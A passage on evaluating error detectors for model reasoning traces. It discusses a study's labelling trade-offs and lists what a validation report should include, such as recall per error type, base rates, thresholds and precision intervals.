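Lim and colleagues explain that a missed error only makes the benchmark smaller, whereas a false label changes the state from which every later experiment starts. The argument is sound because they had plenty of runs and could discard half of the errors. But the misses weren't random, since recall ranged from 37.8% to 70.1% depending on which model had made the errors, and they suggest that weaker models make more obvious ones. The remaining cases probably overrepresent errors that are easy to see.

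### What a validation report should state

- The unit being flagged, and the labelling rule for propagated errors and for errors that the trace later corrects.
- Where the errors came from, how many there are of each kind, and what share of the labels people checked.
- The counts of true and false positives and negatives, separately for injected errors, natural errors and clean controls, with recall for each kind of error.
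- The base rate in the test set, and the F1 from flagging everything.
- The threshold, the data used to choose it, and the costs it assumes.
- What the detector could see, including any reference answer or earlier conversation, and whether it wrote the traces itself.
- Precision at the base rate expected in use, with an interval that includes the uncertainty in R, F and π.
- If flags trigger rewrites, the numbers of answers corrected and spoiled.
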